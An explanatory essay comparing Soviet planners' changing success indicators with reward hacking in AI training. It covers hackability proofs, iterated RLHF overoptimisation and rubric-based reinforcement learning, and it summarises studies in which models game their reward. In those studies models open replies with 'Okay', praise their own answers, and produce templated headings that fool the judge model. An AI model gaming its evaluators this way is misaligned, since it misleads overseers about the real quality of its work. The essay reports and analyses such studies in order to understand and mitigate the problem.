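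Their illustration is milder than the theorem. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the reward includes, true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. But here, pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the omitted attributes stop at zero and the loss is limited. With equal weights, true value ends at 10 if the reward includes one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Each added measure raises the final true value, although optimising for two measures can still leave users worse off than not optimising at all.

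Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a reward that includes only a few attributes can work if the person keeps revising it. Each revision should include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This is guaranteed to work only for small changes and for a robot that doesn't waste resources, so the person has to revise the reward before the robot changes too much. The person could also require the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which adds a constraint instead of another reward.

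### Why no incomplete reward is completely safe

A developer might hope to add enough measures that increasing the reward can never reduce the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this condition precisely. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic (true value 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2), so the reward is hackable. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, more reward never means less true value, so the kitchen can safely be left out. Rewarding every room can still fail if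 the weights are wrong. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the robot gets one point for each, it gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) than for cleaning only the kitchen (true value 3).

Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Suppose again that each room is worth 1. One policy always cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, the first policy has an expected reward of 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

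Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. When a system can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing, so policies with equal reward lie on straight lines or flat surfaces. If the proxy's lines are at even a slight angle to those of the true reward, the two rewards rank some pairs of policies in opposite orders. This is still true among policies close to the best. With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, but a language model's probabilities vary continuously.

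Added measures therefore can't make a reward unhackable unless together they reproduce the true ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues call this standard arguably too strict. Ranking two policies in the wrong order does no harm if training never moves from the better one to the worse one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition. The proxy must first correlate with true reward in the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the reference policy's level. Suppose the worker in the 12-hour example originally spent one hour on each task, for a true value of 3. Paying for √a alone raises this to 3.46, so it isn't hacking in the weaker sense, even though the worker neglects two tasks. Adding the inspector's score at full weight lowers the true value to 2.83, which is hacking because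 it is below the original 3. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how to correct a proxy using feedback, and proves that the corrected proxy isn't hackable in this weaker sense. A developer without a complete reward can therefore guarantee that training won't leave the model worse than the reference policy, but no more than that.

### Applying the models to AI training

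In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems. They assume that an answer has more qualities than the evaluation covers and that the system has limited effort to divide among them. The system may partly pursue the true objective even where nothing rewards it. A parameter λ, from 0 to 1, represents how far the reward, as opposed to the true objective, drives the system's behaviour. If a quality has true importance wᵢ and weight rᵢ in the reward, the system acts as if the quality's weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. If the reward omits the quality, rᵢ is 0 and the weight becomes (1 − λ)wᵢ.

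The paper proves that an omitted quality never gets more effort than it should, and usually gets less. It concludes that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. The proof is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Because it only compares the system with an ideal one, it doesn't show that training makes omitted qualities worse than they were before, or that another measure can't help.

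Their formula does change the case for adding another measure. With λ at one half in the 12-hour example, the worker cares equally about pay and true value. Paying for √a alone then leads to hours of 8, 2 and 2 and a true value of 5.66, far above the 3.46 of a worker who cares only about pay. Adding a measure of b that can't be faked raises the true value only to 5.77. Adding the original inspector's score instead lowers it to 4.80, and even a score that pays 0.62 for the first hour of faking, against 1 for real work, lowers it slightly. If a model already does much of what the reward omits, another measure can add little and must be much harder to fake to be useful.

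Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as AI systems get more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If half the pairs interact, 5 tools produce 10 qualities and 20 tools produce 115. With one check per tool, the share of qualities checked falls from half to about a sixth. But this treats each quality as needing its own check, while a single test of the final result can catch mistakes in many tools at once. The argument is stronger for damage that a test of the result would miss, such as files an agent deleted along the way.

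If developers can't check everything, they have to choose. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how much weight each item in a benchmark should have when AI companies train their models to raise the total score. For a single item, the best weight is:

v = w × x / (x + rs)

w is the item's value to society, x is how easily companies can improve it, s is the noise in its score and r is the companies' dislike of risk. If rs equals x, the item should get half the weight that its value alone would suggest. A quality can therefore be important and still be a poor choice for the next measure, if its score is mostly noise or nobody knows how to improve it.

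Haupt and colleagues applied this to a standard collection of language-model tests, using a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Judged by those preferences, every mathematics benchmark was worse than some other test. The cheapest way to improve was training on example answers for half of the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and more initial training on text for only 14 per cent. Weighting the items equally would therefore push companies towards whatever example answers can improve. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences are only one view of what matters. Their formula also treats every higher score as a real improvement, so it can help a developer decide which omitted part of the goal to measure, but it can't predict whether a model will fake that measure.

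## Replacing a gamed measure with a better one

Replacing a measure means moving all the weight in the reward from an old measure to a new one. A planner can also stop part of the way, and a single number, w, covers every case:

reward = (1 − w) × old measure + w × new measure

In this example, the worker has 12 hours to divide among three tasks, and the employer has so far paid only for √a. The table shows the true value under two possible new measures, neither of which the worker can fake.

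| Weight on the new measure (w) | New measure: √b | New measure: √a + √b + √c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 0.5 | 4.90 | 5.66 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 6.00 |

Replacing √a with √b achieves nothing, because the worker abandons the first task for the second and the gaming is fully displaced. The employer does better to replace √a only halfway. If the new measure is the complete one, any weight left on √a pulls hours back to the first task, so the employer should replace √a entirely. Full replacement makes sense when the new measure includes everything the old one got right.

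Soviet planners made two main attempts to replace gross output as an indicator, with sales in 1965 and with normative net output in 1979. The choice of indicator was already a familiar problem before the first attempt, and Nove (1958) discussed it in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*.

### From gross output to sales

In an example with invented figures, a clothing factory has enough machines to make 1,000 coats a year. It can make plain coats from expensive wool, priced at 100 roubles each, or embroidered coats from cheap cloth, priced at 60. Both take the same machine time, and the shops want 500 of each.

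Under gross output, the factory earns credit for 80,000 roubles if it makes what the shops want and 100,000 if it makes only wool coats. It also gains by using more expensive cloth. If it replaces 30 roubles' worth of cloth in the embroidered coat with 50 roubles' worth, and the planned price rises to match, each coat earns 20 roubles more credit with no extra sewing.

In 1965, Kosygin proposed counting only goods that were sold. He reasoned that an enterprise making poor goods would struggle to sell them and miss its plan. Kushnirsky, who had worked for almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan, says the purpose was to give demand a larger role.

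In the example, this works perfectly if the shops can refuse what they don't want. The factory can sell only 500 wool coats, for 50,000 roubles, and has to make 500 embroidered ones to reach 80,000. But if coats are so scarce that shops and customers take whatever arrives, 1,000 wool coats bring in 100,000 roubles, and sales rank the factory's choices exactly as gross output did.

Soviet buyers often had little choice, and after 1965 the sales target favoured deluxe cookware and more expensive clothing, which brought in more roubles per item. A factory games this target when, to raise its sales figure, it stops making cheap saucepans that people want. Making deluxe saucepans isn't gaming in itself, since some people want those too.

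The change to sales removed one reward for waste, because half-finished goods and goods that nobody would take no longer counted. The reward for using costly materials remained, because the price of a coat still included the price of its cloth.

The 1965 reform wasn't a pure replacement either. Kosygin thought a sales target wasn't enough by itself, so he kept targets for the main assortment of goods, the wage fund, profit and profitability, and payments to and from the state budget. But he cut the labour targets from four to one, keeping only the wage fund because the state had to keep incomes in line with the supply of consumer goods.

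### From sales to normative net output

Normative net output takes materials out of the calculation. The fixed value added that planners credit to each product, its norm, has three parts:

norm = L + kL + p × (processing cost)

L is the pay of the workers who make the product, including social insurance contributions. The coefficient k adds a share of the pay of managers and service staff. Processing cost is the cost of the product excluding materials, and p is a standard rate of profit on that cost. Planners find an enterprise's total by multiplying the quantity of each product by its norm and adding the results.

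For the two coats, let k be 0.5 and p be 25 per cent, and ignore processing costs other than pay:

| Roubles per coat | Wool | Embroidered |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 85 | 30 |
| Production workers' pay (L) | 8 | 16 |
| Other staff's pay (kL) | 4 | 8 |
| Standard profit | 3 | 6 |
| Credit under gross output | 100 | 60 |
| Credit under normative net output | 15 | 30 |

Measuring net output reverses the ranking of the two coats. A factory that made 1,000 wool coats to raise gross output now does best by making 1,000 embroidered ones, which give it 30,000 roubles of net output instead of 15,000. The shops still get only half of what they want, but they are now short of wool coats instead of embroidered ones.

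Normative net output removes the reward for using costly materials. A factory gains nothing by making the same coat from more expensive cloth, because the norm doesn't change. But the indicator doesn't reward saving cloth either, so wasting it doesn't lower the factory's score.

Whether the new indicator favours labour-intensive products also depends on what the factory is short of. In the example, machine time is the limit, and the embroidered coat earns twice as much credit per coat as the wool one. If the factory is short of workers instead, neither coat has an advantage, because both earn 1.25 roubles of credit per rouble of pay. Under gross output, the wool coat earns 8.3 and the embroidered coat 2.5. The new indicator would therefore have distorted the choice of products less in a branch short of labour than in one short of machines.

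Suppose a coat earns its norm plus a fraction m of its materials. This is gross output when m is 1 and normative net output when m is 0. When m is about 0.27, the coats earn the same credit, so the factory can follow the shops' orders without losing any. But planners couldn't have solved the problem by finding this number, because every pair of products has its own break-even point and a clothing factory makes far more than two products.

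The bias towards labour-intensive goods is better evidence of what the indicator rewarded than of how Soviet industry changed, because the 1979 decree introduced several other indicators.

### Steel pipe in tonnes and metres

Steel pipe raised the same problem in physical units. Planners set targets in tonnes, which rewarded thick walls. A pipe 219 millimetres across weighs about 31.5 kilograms a metre with a 6-millimetre wall and 41.6 kilograms with an 8-millimetre wall. A mill can therefore meet a target of 10,000 tonnes with 317 kilometres of the thinner pipe or 240 kilometres of the thicker. If the thinner pipe is strong enough, choosing the thicker one means customers get 77 kilometres less usable pipe.

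Planners then tried measuring output in running metres, which rewarded the works for making each tonne of steel go further. The attempt failed because customers began to order thicker pipe, probably because the state rationed steel products. A customer with an allotment of 10 kilometres could get about a third more steel by ordering pipe with 8-millimetre walls instead of 6-millimetre ones. The new measure corrected the works' incentive to waste metal but gave customers an incentive to order more metal than they needed.

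Planners eventually used tonnes and metres together without stating which took precedence. Suppose a factory has to deliver 10,000 tonnes and 280 kilometres of pipe. If its customers want only thick pipe, 10,000 tonnes comes to 240 kilometres, 14 per cent short of the length target. If they want only thin pipe, 280 kilometres weighs about 8,800 tonnes, 12 per cent short of the weight target. The factory can miss one target, ignore its customers' orders or produce more than planned, and the plan doesn't specify which.

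In 1979 the economist Gertrude Schroeder called the wider pattern a "treadmill of reforms", a phrase Hewett also uses. Holzman (1982) predicted that the 1979 reform would not be the last because, like its predecessors, it did not address the economy's fundamental problems. In 1984 the government began experiments in five industrial ministries, which Hewett took to be preparation for the next round of reform.

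Holzman also points out that performance kept deteriorating through successive reforms. Industrial growth fell from more than 11 per cent a year in the late 1950s to about a third of that in the late 1970s. This is weak evidence about indicators, since growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to gaming.

### Retraining the reward model

AI developers repeatedly replace the reward model in iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the model to score higher on the reward model. In the iterated version, they then collect comparisons of the updated model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), developers have used this method for Claude and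 Meta's Llama models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely go through the process only once.

A single round of training against a reward model is prone to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. The reward model learned from answers that the policy gave before this training. As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike those, and the reward model scores them less reliably. The next round of comparisons covers the new answers, including those that exploited the old reward model.

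Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this solves the problem or only postpones it. Human comparisons are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human raters. The reward models they trained had only 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds:

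- the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better of each pair;
- a new reward model learned from those choices;
- the policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps, while the researchers checked its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the new reward model and the gold model.

The gap between the two scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at that distance if the policy was restarted each round. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and every method tested still showed a little overoptimisation after four.

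The results depended heavily on how the researchers replaced the reward model. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from its original version each round also worked best. When the researchers instead continued training an overoptimised policy, it didn't recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

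The experiment favoured retraining in one respect, because the gold model both supplied the comparisons and served as the final test, which made the raters' judgement the true objective by definition. Human raters make mistakes, and a policy that learned to exploit them would look successful in a test like this one. Wolf and colleagues also point out that a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy, so repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge.

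### When retraining moves the gaming

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found clear signs of displacement after retraining. They trained a model to reply to patients as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. During training, the reward model's score kept rising, while the score on a separate counselling benchmark reached 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. One such reply is harmless, but a counsellor who opens most replies this way sounds mechanical.

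A second language model had read samples from a parallel training run and listed 20 habits of this kind. To repair the reward model, the researchers used the list to build about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring answer that had none of the habits with an answer that had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, then trained a policy against the new reward model.

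The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, but the habits that emerged were mostly different from the first set. An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal this change, since the old reward model predicted 78.5 per cent of preferences correctly and the new one 78.6 per cent. The experiment covers only one retraining, and the new pairs came from a list of known faults instead of fresh judgements by psychologists. The gaming changed form, but the experiment does not show whether the total harm rose or fell.

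Retraining has a different difficulty with faults that accompany good answers. *Alignment Tampering*, a 2026 study, used a model deliberately trained to write better answers when it included biased content, such as praise for a particular brand. A rater who picks the better answer therefore also picks the biased one, and the reward model learns to favour both quality and bias. The study reports five rounds of retraining, with GPT-4.1 ranking the answers. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth.

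The improvement came about because, by the later rounds, the policies that supplied the new comparisons put the bias in nearly every answer. Both answers in a pair usually contained it, so choosing between them no longer taught the reward model to prefer it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. The researchers planted this bias, and whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between a fault and quality is an open question.

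### Why Soviet planners made less headway

The simplest difference is that even a small reward model can learn that something is good only in moderation, while normative net output gives each product a fixed credit and adds up the credits. Whatever credits the planners choose, the 501st wool coat earns as much as the first, although the shops want only 500. A factory with limited machine time therefore does best by making only the coat with the highest credit. Changing the credits can change which coat that is, but it can't make the factory want to produce 500 of each unless the credits are exactly equal.

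Reward models can run into the same limit. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can reinforce the errors a policy exploits, because the policy's output determines what the next reward model learns from. In their simulation, the true objective was a narrow peak in ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network retrained on the 50 most recent examples. The policy first approached the peak, then drifted away. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true objective, and a larger one could improve the result substantially. Wolf and colleagues also got better results with the larger of their two reward models.

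The two kinds of replacement also differ in how they use past gaming. Each new reward model in the Wolf experiment was trained on comparisons of answers that had exploited the previous one, and the most successful version also kept all the earlier comparisons. Soviet planners wrote a new formula in response to complaints about the old one. Sales came closest to measuring what customers thought of the goods, but customers who have to take a wool coat or go without can't show that they would prefer an embroidered one. Planned prices weakened the measure further because they reflected little of what goods were worth to buyers. When planners later moved to net output, which credits goods for the processing they contain, they gave up even this link to the customer.

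The researchers could also start each round with a policy that had never learned to exploit any reward model, while a ministry could not reset a factory in this way. They could also replace the measure much sooner. The Soviet decrees of 1965 and 1979 were fourteen years apart, long enough for factories to adapt their whole range of products to the indicator in force. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about revising an incomplete reward holds only if the revision comes before the system has changed too much.

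The counselling experiment offers some support for frequent revision. In the parallel run, Baldo and colleagues kept the original reward model but had the second language model look for new habits every five training steps. Each habit it found incurred a half-point penalty, which lapsed when the policy stopped triggering it. Over the last quarter of training, the benchmark score averaged 3.84, compared with 3.39 without penalties. Replies at the end of training showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties.

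Even then, the revision came after the gaming. Replies that began with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered them, and the most common habits never disappeared completely.

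## Long lists of indicators and criteria

A planner who can't find one good measure can keep the old one and add others, hoping that a long enough list leaves no way to score well without doing good work. The 12-hour worker shows how this could work, since he neglects nothing once the employer pays honestly for all three tasks. But that employer puts a price on each task, whereas Soviet enterprises were told to meet every target, often with no guidance on which to miss if they couldn't meet them all. The government shortened the list in 1965 but had made it long again by 1979.

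### The cut of 1965

Accounts of the 1965 reform, such as the one on the Russian history site bibliotekar.ru, often report a cut from 30 indicators to 9, but both numbers depend on how one counts. Kosygin named five headings under which ministries would still set targets: sales, the main assortment, the wage fund, profit and profitability, and payments to and from the budget. He then added three more: centrally funded investment and the new capacity it created, new technology, and supplies of materials and equipment. That makes eight headings, or nine if profit and profitability count separately, or eleven if the budget payments and investment headings are also split in two. *Kosygin Reforms*, an encyclopedia entry, gives seven, which matches the first five headings with their pairs split.

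The figure of 30 is less certain. According to the CIA's *Kosygin's Proposals for Reorganizing Soviet Economic Management* (1965), the reform would free enterprises from detailed assignments "numbering 30 to 40 in some cases". This counts only the assignments removed, so the old lists at those enterprises must have been longer, while other enterprises may have had fewer targets to remove.

Central control also shrank less than the count suggests. Kushnirsky notes that the reform left the main investment targets unchanged. The CIA expected the centre to keep setting quarterly delivery schedules and naming customers, though in less detail as enterprises made more contracts directly with each other. A separate CIA report on the new enterprise statute found that such contracts would supplement, not replace, central production and delivery assignments in heavy industry.

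Kosygin argued for a shorter list because profit already reflects costs and the quantity, assortment and quality of goods, so it could replace several targets. He also argued that setting four labour targets discouraged enterprises from finding their own ways to raise productivity. Suppose a factory's plan allows 500 workers at an average wage of 1,200 roubles a year, for a wage fund of 600,000 roubles. The director could do the same work with 480 more skilled workers at 1,250 roubles each. This costs the state the same, but breaks the target for the average wage. If the ministry sets only the wage fund, the director can make the change.

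### The longer list of 1979

During the 1970s, planners brought back labour productivity as a target and added targets for quality. The decree of July 1979 went further, and the government issued more than 80 regulations to carry it out. Its main targets for enterprises covered almost everything a factory does:

| Kind | Targets |
|---|---|
| Production | Normative net output, or another measure of output in some branches; main products in physical units; goods in the top quality category |
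| Labour | Labour productivity; wages per rouble of output; a ceiling on the number of employees; reductions in manual work |
| Finance | Profit, or lower costs in some branches |
| Investment | A ceiling on state-funded investment; new capacity brought into use |
| Technology | New products and processes; the savings they produce |
| Supply | Deliveries of the main materials; reductions in materials used per unit |

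Labour productivity and the number of employees, which Kosygin had removed from the list, were back on it. The new output indicator didn't fully replace sales, which were still used to check whether an enterprise had honoured its delivery contracts.

Gertrude Schroeder judged in 1982, before the full results were in, that the decree and its regulations were more steps on the "treadmill of reforms" she had described in 1979. In 1984, Hewett thought her point "well taken, but incomplete", because Western specialists, who called for reform year after year, were on the treadmill too.

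If Hewett is right that the decree was virtually stillborn, it is also a poor test of long lists. Factories would hardly have worked under the new rules, so the poor results can't show how those rules affected gaming. There is better evidence from the 1930s, when bonuses officially depended on the whole plan but gross output dominated in practice.

### Why more targets can mean more choice

An extra target restricts a manager only if the manager can meet it along with the others. If a factory can meet any 4 of its 5 targets, its manager has 5 ways to choose which one to miss. If it can meet any 16 of 20, the manager has 4,845 ways to choose which 4 to miss.

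Targets can conflict even when each is reasonable, because many of them are linked by arithmetic. Output equals the number of workers times output per worker, so a factory limited to 500 workers, each producing 2,000 roubles' worth of goods, can meet an output target of 1 million roubles. Suppose the ministry later raises the output target to 1.1 million but leaves the other targets unchanged. If the director can raise output per worker by only 5 per cent, the factory must either miss the new target by producing 1.05 million roubles' worth or hire 24 more workers and exceed the limit. Such mismatches were common enough for Kosygin to complain of frequent changes to approved plans and of plans whose sections didn't fit together.

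If the plan doesn't rank its targets, the director has to guess which failure superiors will forgive. If everyone knows that output comes first, a list of 20 targets can work much like a single output target. The other 19 still give superiors grounds for criticising a director they distrust, which may discourage the most blatant gaming, but this criticism is too uncertain for the director to plan production around it.

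Longer lists of targets are also harder to check. A ministry that sets 5 targets has 10 pairs to reconcile, and one that sets 20 has 190. According to Kushnirsky, the national plan ran to dozens of volumes. Planners who can't check all of this have to rely on the enterprises' own reports, so a longer list can leave more room for misreporting.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

AI developers use long rubrics for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually written for one question. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

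Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a man weighing 65 kilograms whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but giving that much at once is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. With the weights they used in training, the rubric looks like this:

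| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 |
| Explains what the blood result means | 0.3 |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. A short answer that applies the formula, recommends the right dose and avoids the last mistake scores 2.9 / 5.3, or 0.55. A long answer that meets every criterion except the dose scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81, even though the patient would be better off with the short one.

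Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a wrong dose as more serious than its fixed weight implies. This version gave the best results overall, though the reason for a score is harder to trace.

### Where rubrics helped

The experiments used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Other language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The baseline used a judge that marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with this baseline, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

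A separate experiment trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other questions from it. It helps show how much of the gain came from the list itself:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
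| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone helped by about the same amount, and combining them helped more. Training on the full rubric did somewhat better than training on only the essential criteria (37.2 per cent against 34.9 per cent). But a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

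The HealthBench gains have a serious weakness as evidence because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers during both training and testing in the main experiment. A model that had learned to fool that judge would have scored well in both. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reassuring because the test has fixed correct answers, but the gain was much smaller.

Other researchers have also found benefits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test, but trained better models.

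### Thirty criteria and still room for gaming

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer lists, averaging about 30 criteria per question in medicine and about 27 in science. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, it also scored the trained model's answers to questions from other datasets, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers as a check. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which is why developers rarely use such a judge for every training answer.

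The 8-billion-parameter medical model improved at first according to both judges. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length.

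A Soviet factory with too many targets couldn't meet them all, so it had to choose which to neglect. The medical model didn't have to choose, because the training judge gave it credit for work it hadn't done. By the judge's count, the model earned about 98 per cent of the available reward on its training questions.

Some of the criteria also overlapped or tested wording and format. One rubric had 16 criteria for a parent's question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Yang and colleagues sorted them into five groups of similar criteria. One criterion required the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another required each of two names for the condition to appear at least twice, and a third required a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Two others required a brief, focused answer. A model can meet most of these with a template, and a short answer to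 the question would fail several.

Under GRPO, a bad criterion can do as much damage in a long list as it would alone, even if each of 30 equal criteria makes up only about 3 per cent of the reward. Suppose eight answers get identical marks on 29 criteria, and one of them wins the thirtieth with a trick. Its score is only 0.03 higher, but GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, which is also small. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the thirtieth criterion had been the only one. This is most likely to happen late in training, when most answers already get full marks on the other criteria.

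In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one flaw to an otherwise ordinary rubric reward. Their judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for a particular feature, such as favoured words or the model's praise for its own answer. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the model may not have produced the feature often enough to discover the bonus.

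Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4. One bad item therefore more than cancelled the benefit of the rest of the rubric. The bonus was unusually large, however, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if it scored more than 0.5 on the rubric. On the instruction-following dataset, the model began to exploit favoured words around step 116, but self-praise only around step 478. The favoured words already tended to appear in good answers, so ordinary training made them more common before the model had learned to exploit them.

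### Judge errors and gaps in the list

A model can game a rubric because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three leading models from different developers act as reference judges and mark the answers against the same rubrics. For criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit, they calculated how much of that credit, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

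| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, read in claims that weren't in the answer, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. For example, when a criterion requires both a diagnosis and a reason for it, a judge may give full credit for the diagnosis alone. Splitting such criteria might reduce the first kind of mistake, but it would make the list even longer.

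Even with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but strong evaluators who judged overall quality without the rubrics preferred the original model's. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the latter group preferred the original on 78.4 per cent of questions. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

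This looks like displacement, because the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, and the model supplied more of it at the expense of qualities the rubrics covered poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the presence-based criteria were correlated with longer answers, more claims and lower overall quality, though this doesn't show that the criteria caused them. The model trained with the strong judge also kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training. HealthBench uses rubrics too, so it may also reward completeness and be a poor held-out measure of anything rubrics tend to miss.

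### Rewarding a random part of the list

Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Testing still uses the full rubric.

The example of the eight answers shows why dropout might work. If dropout removes half the criteria, the trick that wins only the thirtieth criterion gets its advantage of 2.6 only half the time, for an average of 1.3. An answer that beats the others on ten criteria keeps its lead unless dropout removes all ten, which happens about once in a thousand times. Dropout therefore weakens the reward for a narrow trick much more than the reward for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer a related argument, but treat it as an intuition that their experiments don't establish.

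For the model with 8 billion parameters, averages over steps 400 to 600 were as follows:

| Criteria dropped | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: criteria wrongly credited | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

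The improvements were largest on criteria that require substance. With half the criteria dropped, answers met 44.0 per cent of the medical criteria about the patient's context, up from 31.3 per cent, according to the stronger judge. Dropping about 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower overall score than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

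Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an even chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes all three half the time. In the main comparison, this raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes. They also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated one answer from another. This scored 27.0 per cent on the medical questions, compared with 28.2 per cent for the unchanged rubric.

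The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. The exception was a medical model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 26.2 and 23.1 per cent in two runs with half the criteria dropped, against 23.2 per cent without dropout. Chance can therefore produce a difference as large as any of the medical gains in the main comparison. In the same setting, block dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in one pair of runs and lower in the other. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are harder to attribute to chance.

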